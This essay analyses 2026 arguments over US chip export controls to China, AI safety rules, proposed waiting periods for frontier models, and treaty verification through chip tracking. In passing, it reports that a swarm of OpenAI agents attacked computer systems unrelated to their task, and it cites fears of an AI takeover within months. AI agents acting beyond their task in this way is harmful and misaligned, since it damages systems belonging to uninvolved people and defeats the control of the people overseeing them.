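Alexander wrote his essay in 2025 to answer people who said safety rules would make America lose to China. He started from a tenfold American lead in computing power, which he thought was worth one to two years. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous behaviour, had budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, and compared that with a training cost of at least $25 billion for a model like GPT-6:

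$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1 percent

People at AI laboratories told him that staffing, complexity and delay would bring the real cost to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. A 2 percent cost would cut the tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold.

He argued that selling chips to China would do far more damage. He cited Institute for Progress projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China.

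That last figure covers only new chips, so it isn't directly comparable with a tenfold lead in all chips. But the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so new chips quickly outweigh old ones. Suppose the United States starts with 10 units of computing power and China with 1. If the total grows 3.3-fold in a year and two-thirds of the growth goes to the United States, the American lead falls to about 2.8-fold.

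The table converts these changes into time using Alexander's estimate that a tenfold lead is worth one to two years, and the assumption that multiplying the lead by a given factor always adds the same amount of time. A 3.2-fold lead is then worth half as much time as a tenfold one.

| Change | Lead afterwards | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8-fold | 3–6 days |
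| Safety rules that add 10% | 9.1-fold | 15–30 days |
| Ten successive increases of 10% | 3.9-fold | 5–10 months |
| A year of large chip sales to China | 2.8-fold | 6.5–13 months |

Alexander conceded that his estimate might be ten times too low and that many such costs could add up. The middle rows show these possibilities. The chip-sales figure describes a scenario that hasn't happened. Washington allowed sales of the H200, but Beijing held up most of the imports, and the American lead in computing power was still seven- to ninefold in late 2026.

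In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of this but disputes the 1 to 2 percent figure. He argues that a company can't keep safety work separate from everything else it does. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, and he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He also expects safety rules to grow once they exist, and doubts that the young researchers labs compete to hire want more compliance work.

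He is surely right that the true cost is higher than the testing budget, but the Facebook example doesn't show how much higher, because nobody knows how fast Facebook would move without its lawyers. On the table's assumptions, safety rules would have to make training about three and a half times as expensive to do as much harm as a year of large chip sales.

Krishnan's second argument is harder to answer. He lists five unknowns, including how suddenly AI will improve, how difficult it is to make AI behave as intended and how soon China can catch up. If each has four possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. In some of them, such as a close race in which AI improves itself, even a modest delay could be disastrous. In others, the American lead is so secure that safety rules would barely reduce it. No one can determine from Alexander's percentages which combination is the real one.

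On the chip controls themselves the two writers agree. Krishnan calls embargoes "probably good", even though he thinks they help Huawei.

### Will anyone use the time for safety?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, provides the best test so far. Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability would let developers greatly reduce the risk.

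At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces his statement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

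The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he suspects that this is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying only one training run, so most of the research that leads to more capable models continues.

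If postponing a training run slows progress so little, Krishnan has less reason to fear delay, because rules that require such postponements are unlikely to let China win the race. They are also unlikely to make anyone much safer unless the company uses the six weeks to reduce risk, for instance by protecting the weights better. That protection could be very valuable even if the next model arrives almost on time.

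Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Lifland thinks this wait would matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period when AI is automating AI research. He estimates it would then postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

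Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a law would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's estimates. They explain that companies can continue research during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

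None of this comes close to a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants to stop the car instead.

Amodei wants 12 to 24 extra months, but by his own figures the US lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12. Even if every American company waited until China caught up, they would probably gain too little time. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, which would make the shortfall far bigger and an agreement with China close to essential.

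However far behind China is, a US company can wait only as long as its lead over other US companies lasts. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI, it can wait about two months before OpenAI passes it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that both companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help.

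The US government has so far sought to preserve the country's AI lead over China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On that reasoning, a longer lead is never a reason to slow down, because slowing down would shorten it.

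Amodei's position is more consistent than Bessent's, if Amodei can get the laws he wants. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers worries about China by pointing to other ways of holding it back, including the three chip bills in the defence package, and by arguing that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with that, but not with Anthropic's wider strategy of competing at the frontier so that rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that this strategy also makes rivals race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's practices are nowhere near good enough to justify it.

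### Would fewer developers be safer?

The argument in *Export Controls Are AI Safety* that fewer developers would mean less risk doesn't depend on how anyone uses a lead. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose there are six leading developers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent

With only four developers, the overall risk falls to 19 percent. If all six remain and each halves its own risk, the overall risk falls to 14 percent. On these numbers, keeping two Chinese companies out of the race would help, but less than making all six developers more careful.

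The real benefit would be smaller than in this example, because the controls delay Chinese developers without removing them. They also do not restrict American developers. The attacks that alarmed Amodei came from an American company's agents, and he says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The argument is stronger for misuse. Most leading Chinese models are open, and no one can take back a model that people have downloaded. Bessent said that attackers were using Chinese models in cyberattacks. If a chip shortage delays a Chinese lab's next open model by six months, everyone else has six more months to fix the weaknesses that attackers could use it to exploit.

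People who agree that only a few developers should have powerful AI may still disagree about which few. Zilan Qian, the critic that essay replies to, asks why American researchers so readily expect a person from China to help with research on export controls. She explains their mistake with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's position shapes what they think. A Chinese researcher who fears an AI catastrophe may see an American monopoly on the technology as a separate danger.

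The reply to Qian concedes that holding back Chinese frontier models may not be necessary for safety yet, since current models seemed well below a dangerous level. Amodei's account of the OpenAI incident suggests that this judgement was too optimistic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. But this danger is as much a reason to restrict American models as Chinese ones.

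### Do the controls make an agreement with China harder?

Aleš Ziegler and other critics on the Effective Altruism Forum see the controls as hostile acts that make a joint pause harder to reach. They have a point, because a pause would leave each country roughly where it was, and the country that was behind might suspect that this was the purpose, especially after its rival had refused for years to sell it chips.

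In 2026 China agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States while the controls were in place, which doesn't fit a stronger version of this view, that it would refuse any such talks until they ended. That September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported.

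In mid-November the channel was still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

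So a major new control didn't stop the two leaders from reaching an agreement on AI in the same week. But that agreement was easy to reach. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower one in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither agreement requires anyone to slow down AI development. A pause would require that, so each side would need much more confidence that the other was complying.

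The controls are not the only obstacle to a pause treaty. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety in Shenzhen, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. An American government with that view is unlikely to sign a pause treaty whether or not it lifts the controls. Xi's statement commits China to little, and China has its own reasons to want the US to slow down, since it is behind.

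Some people think the controls could help in negotiations by giving the United States something to offer. To reduce the risk from AI this way, Washington would have to trade them for safety concessions, which it hasn't tried to do. It suspended the affiliates rule in return for minerals, and allowed H200 sales without announcing any Chinese concession. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 suggests that offering older chips would win few concessions. Newer chips might win more, since sellers in China ask far more for them than Americans pay. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make newer chips harder to offer, because a president would need a new law to include them in a deal while the act's ban lasted.

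Others see the controls as the best option if there is no agreement with China, but they disagree about what to do first. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. Lifland's plan would send a clearer signal than Amodei's, but it would use up some of the US lead before Washington knew whether Beijing would agree.

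*Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that controls and engagement can go on together, partly because different people do them. Government agencies and RAND work on the controls, while organisations such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese developers. The essay ranks combining them as the best policy, controls alone as second best and engagement alone as worst. It compares the combination to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on reactor safety and waste.

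The nuclear comparison leaves out what other countries got in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Chip controls offer China nothing like that. Supervised access to rented chips would have been a partial equivalent, but the November rule restricted access instead.

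Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations has argued for working with Beijing. If chip bans do little to hold back Chinese AI, the United States would give up little by relaxing them in exchange for a safety agreement. But the less the bans hurt China, the less it would concede to have them lifted. The bans could still hurt China enough to give the United States leverage, yet be too weak to keep China from the AI frontier, and the evidence from 2026 fits that middle position best.

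Location checks on chips would be useful with or without an agreement. Alexander points out that they would help against smuggling now and could help monitor an international pause later. China would probably trust the checks more if they also covered American data centres, which no chip bill proposes.

### How much depends on when dangerous AI arrives?

Many of these disagreements are mainly about timing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others are sceptical of such early dates.

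If Christiano is right, it hardly matters whether controls help Huawei grow, because China can't create a leading chip industry in a year. But new limits on chip sales wouldn't do much in that time either, since developers would mostly use chips they already have. Limits on renting chips would work faster because they affect chips already in data centres. A treaty that took years to negotiate would come too late, so the most useful diplomacy would be an agreement the two leaders could reach within weeks, such as a working incident channel or a short joint halt.

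If dangerous AI is 10 or 15 years away, the case for the controls is weaker. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage some time in the 2030s, so the United States could lose its advantage in computing power before dangerous AI arrived, while any distrust the controls had caused would remain. The two countries would also have time to negotiate and to test ways of checking compliance, and China's strength in factories and robots would matter more.

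Alexander also discusses an argument for keeping the lead small. Chip independence is perhaps China's fifth priority now, but it might become the first if China fell too far behind, and China might then catch up sooner. He finds this too clever, and notes that anyone who believes it can't also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they shrink the lead. The argument has some force over a decade but almost none over a year, because even a panicked government can't build chip factories that fast.

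Amodei and Lifland both think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks developers need many years to be confident that superintelligence is safe. A lead of 6 to 12 months would give developers a useful part of the time they need if Amodei is right. If Lifland is right, that lead is far too short, and the controls matter more for their effect on a future agreement.

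## What did the China argument gain safety advocates, and what did it cost them?

The China argument probably helped safety advocates bring a requirement to track exported chips close to becoming law. It did not get them binding federal rules for American AI developers, and it tied them to allies who mostly want the United States to build advanced AI faster. Critics also blame the argument for attacks on safety advocates and for the use of "beat China" as a case against domestic regulation, but industry and the White House had their own reasons for both.

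### Advocacy or scandal?

In late 2025 Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three chip measures into the next defence bill. Safety advocates had worked for such measures for years, but the Nvidia scandal broke shortly before that agreement and gave politicians their own reason to act.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act in March. On 17 July, almost four months before Jensen Huang resigned, Chow reported that senators were set to add both bills and the MATCH Act to their defence bill. The scandal therefore can't explain why the bills existed or why senators had chosen them.

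The scandal may explain how the bills got past the stage at which GAIN AI failed. Speaker Mike Johnson backed limits on China's access to chips on the day Huang resigned, and Tim Scott endorsed the bills three weeks later. According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott opened the Huang hearing by saying, "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized." The scandal probably persuaded Scott, though a chairman may also withhold approval to bargain over details.

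*The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, an Associated Press report by Chan (2026), described a wider debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep chips from China. Scissors and Wong, who urged Congress to take advantage of the scandal, plainly thought it had improved the odds. But the scandal didn't end conservative opposition. Five days after Huang resigned, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

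After GAIN AI failed, the administration had also approved the sale of almost 880,000 advanced chips to China, which gave Congress something specific to object to. The White House had opposed GAIN AI but took no public position on the three new bills in July, before the scandal. Advocates and China hawks had probably brought the bills close to approval by then, and the scandal helped to win the approvals that remained. It is even harder to say how much of the earlier progress safety groups can claim credit for, because the hawks wanted most of the same measures.

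The China argument positioned safety advocates to benefit from the Megaspeed scandal. Because the scandal involved smuggled chips and a suspected Chinese spy, it helped bills about smuggling and China, but it would have done little for a bill about losing control of AI.

### Access to Republican offices

Jim Banks promoted the GAIN AI Act on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First amendment". Safety advocates who supported the bill could offer him technical help, outside endorsements and a letter signed jointly with the conservative group American Compass. They would have had much less to offer him if they had asked only for federal testing of American models.

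Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a Washington Examiner article that credited "effective altruists" in Washington with some of the strongest bills to preserve the American lead in AI, under both Biden and Trump. If the article was right, some advocates had won influence with Republicans. But Jim Banks, Tom Cotton and Brian Mast had their own reasons to keep chips from China, and groups like the Foundation for Defense of Democracies could also help them.

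The China argument seems to have gained safety advocates real access, but there is little sign that it extended beyond chips. A more valuable gain would be a Republican who worked with them on chips and then came to support rules for American laboratories. Josh Hawley, a China hawk, did propose compulsory testing of advanced models, but he had already been attacking large technology companies for years, which is enough to explain his proposal. The Senate's 99–1 vote to protect state AI laws also suggests that Republicans would defy the industry without hearing a China argument.

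### Influence on what the bills require

Safety advocates' strongest claim to influence is the Chip Security Act. A senator who only wants China to have fewer chips can ban sales and punish smugglers. Checking the location of every exported chip is a more unusual idea, and researchers interested in governing AI through computing power had already worked on it in detail. IAPS published its plan for delay-based location checks in 2024, the year before Cotton introduced the act. Alexander lists location tags among the measures safety advocates were pushing for.

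By December 2026, the idea of tracking exported chips was familiar enough for Elizabeth Warren to state it briefly. Faisal quotes her as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so officials can tell which country it goes to.

Smuggling alone could have led Congress to the idea of tracking chips. American officials were already hiding tracking devices in suspicious shipments, and the reason for doing so does not depend on a theory of AI risk. The researchers' contribution was probably to make tracking look cheap and practical on a large scale, which matters because the chip industry's main objection to the bill was that tracking might not work.

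### Using chip controls to check a treaty

Some safety advocates, including Alexander, value chip tracking partly because it could one day help enforce a limit on AI training. Rehman gives this as a reason to make Commerce's optional record of exported chips compulsory.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft of such a treaty in 2025. In it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the diffusion rule's threshold for model weights. Members would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

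An H100 running at 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. The total work needed to reach the limit is therefore:

10^24 ÷ (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 29,000 H100-days

Sixteen H100s would take about five years to do this, so MIRI's proposal can exempt very small clusters. But 10,000 H100s would take only three days.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 H100s at five sites. Inspectors could check the declaration in this order:

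1. They compare it with manufacturers' and sellers' records, which show that the country received 110,000.
2. They ask for the serial numbers and last known owners of the missing 10,000.
3. They run delay checks on the declared chips and visit sites where the replies look wrong.
4. They add up the computing power each customer rents, in case one customer has spread a large run over several data centres.
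5. They examine what the chips have been computing.

Existing and proposed chip controls would help with the first four steps, but each has large gaps:

| What inspectors need to know | What the chip controls could provide | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are and who owns them | Commerce's optional record of exported chips | Chips used in the United States, older exports and Chinese-made chips |
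| Where the chips are | Delay checks and site visits | Chips kept offline |
| Who rents them | Customer checks under BIS's November 2026 rule | Most customers without a Chinese parent, and rentals below the limit |
| What they compute | Almost nothing | A reliable way to recognise a forbidden training run |

Chips inside the United States are the largest gap in the records, because they make up most of the world's AI computing power. China would be unlikely to accept a treaty that left them out. To cover them, Congress would have to extend the registry to domestic buyers, which would be a much bigger political step than tracking chips sent to Malaysia.

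The November rule's limit on rentals is also too high for MIRI's purpose. A Chinese company can rent about 760 H100s while staying under the limit, and those chips could perform 10^24 operations in 38 days. To match MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s, BIS would have to lower the limit by a factor of nearly 50.

The last step is the hardest technically. Inspectors could require an operator to save copies of a model during training, then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the work on trusted chips and compare the results. This would show whether the declared run happened as described, but it might expose the developer's code and data. Inspectors would also have to account for what the chips did the rest of the time. That is difficult because some training methods make a model generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, and much of this work looks like serving ordinary users.

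A treaty would also need a body that both countries trusted to run the checks, and an agreed response to violations. MIRI said the political will for its proposed agreement did not yet exist.

The case for building the registry early is that sales and ownership records are much easier to keep than to reconstruct. Some of the chance to start early was lost with the diffusion rule's chip inventories. The registry's possible benefit depends on Congress passing the bill, Commerce choosing to keep good records, and two governments later reaching an agreement they have not yet sought.

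### "Beat China" as an argument against safety rules

David Sacks used the race with China to argue against regulating American developers. *What does Trump's AI czar want?* describes him standing beside Trump in December 2025 as Trump introduced his order against state AI laws. Sacks insisted that government had to get out of Silicon Valley's way for the country to beat China to superintelligence. The following month he warned that America could lose the race through too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026).

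Supporters of chip controls can reason in the same way. At the December 2026 hearing, Scott said that losing the race was "not an option" and neither was sitting it out, according to Hendrix's transcript. A senator who believes this has as much reason to vote against a pause in AI development as to vote for the chip bills.

Technology executives had used the China argument since at least 2018, and Sacks did not get it from safety advocates. He also rejected their conclusion that the United States should restrict chip sales to beat China. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the bill and warned that the United States had to sell chips more widely or risk losing the race to Huawei and China. People who want to beat China can therefore support selling chips or withholding them, depending on which they think will win the race.

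By using the China argument, advocates may have made their own position harder to defend. Someone who has told a senator that falling behind China would be a disaster can't easily tell the same senator that a year's delay is acceptable. The advocate has to argue that a particular safety rule would cause too little delay to matter, and repeat that argument for every new rule.

Alexander replies that safety rules would set the United States back very little compared with chip sales to China, and that some would help it compete. He points to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights. Better protection would make the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan disputes Alexander's cost estimates but agrees that some critics of AI safety argue in bad faith. His example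 is the claim that America must sell its top Nvidia chips to China in order to beat China.

This reply exposes an inconsistency in Sacks's position, but it won't persuade anyone who wants both fewer safety rules and fewer chips in China. Those two views are consistent with each other, and many Republicans who support the chip bills may hold both.

### The attacks on "doomers"

In October 2025, Nvidia attacked the GAIN AI Act as a product of left-wing paranoia spread by "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. This surprised the bill's Republican supporters, since a Republican had introduced it. Nvidia had a strong financial motive, because sales of AI chips to China could have been worth up to $50 billion over the following year.

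Roytburg (2025) reports that Sacks made a broader accusation a few weeks later, blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a network of effective altruist billionaires. The accusation concerned AI's reputation in general, not chip exports, so it was not simply part of Nvidia's campaign.

The China argument probably didn't cause either attack. Nvidia had the same reason to oppose anyone who threatened its sales, and Sacks also fought with safety advocates over state laws and other regulation. But the argument did make it easier for opponents to accuse a group of hiding its real purpose if it is funded by people worried about extinction but campaigns for a bill in the language of economic competition.

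Talking about China did not protect safety advocates from the "doomer" label, but the label doesn't seem to have lost them many Republican votes. White House opposition and Nvidia's lobbying are enough to explain why Congress removed GAIN AI. A few months later, the AI OVERWATCH Act passed its House committee almost unanimously despite similar attacks.

Individual researchers may have been hurt more. Alexander quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who reported "widespread fear" among think-tank researchers and policy experts who publish work against Nvidia's interests. He also mentions an accusation that Nvidia tried to get China hawks pushed out of government. If that is true, Nvidia put pressure on critics of chip sales in general, including people who weren't concerned about AI catastrophe.

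Advocates can fairly answer that a wealthy company was hostile because they threatened its business, and that Republicans judged the bill on its contents. But fear could still discourage researchers from publishing findings that Congress needs, and outsiders would not know what was missing.

### No new duties for American developers

None of the three chip measures would require American labs to test a model, report a training run or keep their systems under human control. The China argument hurt advocates here only if they could have won such requirements without it. Trump revoked Biden's testing and reporting requirements before most of the campaigning for the chip bills, so advocates did not give up those requirements in exchange for the bills.

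Safety advocates also kept working on domestic rules. Alexander describes the common aims of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. Large developers would have to publish a safety policy, check whether their models could help attack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government if so. They could not punish employees who reported violations. Some of the staff time and money spent on chip controls might otherwise have gone into such laws, but nobody has shown how much.

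A clearer limit comes from the coalition itself, because senators' votes on chips don't commit them to anything else. At the Huang hearing, Warren promised to fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, but she kept that aim separate from the case for chip controls. This let senators who oppose domestic rules join her without committing to that aim.

Advocates reply that they pursued the policy that could pass. That is reasonable for 2025 and early 2026, when compulsory federal testing had little chance. It became less convincing in September 2026, when senators began negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Advocates who had used their influence on chips might have less left for that bill.

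### A policy the president can trade away

Trump has repeatedly treated export controls as bargaining tools, as he did with the H20 and the affiliates rule. He has also stayed close to Nvidia, the company the controls restrict most. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence from the company, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

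The China argument may make such bargains easier. If the reason for a control is rivalry with China, a president can say after a friendly summit with Xi Jinping that the reason has weakened. A control based on the dangers of the technology would not depend on the two leaders' relationship.

But Biden's testing and reporting requirements were based partly on those dangers, and Trump still revoked them. The chip controls outlasted them, though in a weaker form. The main problem was that both policies depended on the executive branch, and a different justification would probably not have saved either.

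Advocates want Congress to fix this by writing the controls into law. The three bills would do so in part. A president could not allow Blackwell sales to China on his own while the ban lasted, but could still approve H200 sales unless Congress blocked them. Commerce would also keep much of its discretion over chip tracking. A president who wanted better relations with Nvidia or Beijing could still offer some concessions, though fewer than now.

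### Arguing from premises one rejects

When the administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that it was giving away America's advantage in the name of winning the AI race. He thinks racing to superintelligence could kill everyone, but he argued that officials who put winning first should at least try to win by keeping advanced chips out of China.

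One reader asked why an opponent of the race would help its supporters run it better, and wondered whether such advice made international cooperation less likely. The reader retold a joke in which an engineer about to be guillotined tells his executioners why the blade keeps jamming.

Another reader defended the post by separating three claims:

- **X:** The United States should build superintelligence quickly, before China does.
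- **Y:** The United States should have rules that make it harder for China to catch up.
- **Z:** Nobody should build superintelligence soon.

Mowshowitz rejects X but accepts Z, and he thinks Z is a good reason for Y. Many of the officials he wanted to persuade accepted X and rejected Y. He can validly argue to them that X also supports Y without believing X himself.

A third reader argued that if nobody should build superintelligence soon, American mistakes that slow American laboratories are welcome. Even sending chips abroad might help, because Chinese companies would be less likely than American ones to use them to race towards superintelligence. The reader conceded that keeping chips in Western hands could make it easier to ban dangerous research later, but preferred to gain a few extra years now. Another participant disputed that China merely follows, noting that DeepSeek's founder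 had set out to innovate.

Mowshowitz said in the same post that he disagreed with the race, so readers could judge his argument with that in mind. The candour objection is stronger against advocates who leave out their other reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation promoted GAIN AI to the Senate without mentioning catastrophic risk. That isn't dishonest if the group believed what it wrote, and campaigners usually choose the reasons that matter most to their audience. But leaving out a reason becomes a problem when it would change how a listener sees the policy.

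Chip tracking could become such a case, because a senator may vote for it to catch smugglers and later learn that some of its supporters hope to use it to enforce a pause on American companies. Alexander and Rehman have written publicly about treaty verification, but their readers already take AI risk seriously. A senator who felt misled might trust safety advocates less the next time they asked for something.

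The objection that safety advocates are arguing from a premise they reject does not apply to those who believe the China argument, even if they are mistaken. Alexander writes that people who take superintelligence seriously "actually want to win the race", because they don't want dictators to have it. Amodei has said much the same.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* advises researchers to be open with foreign colleagues that the controls create winners and losers. If advocates were as open in Washington, they would lose little of Warren's support, since she already wants limits on AI development. Being open with Scott would be harder, because they would have to tell him that some of them want the United States to be able to stop racing.
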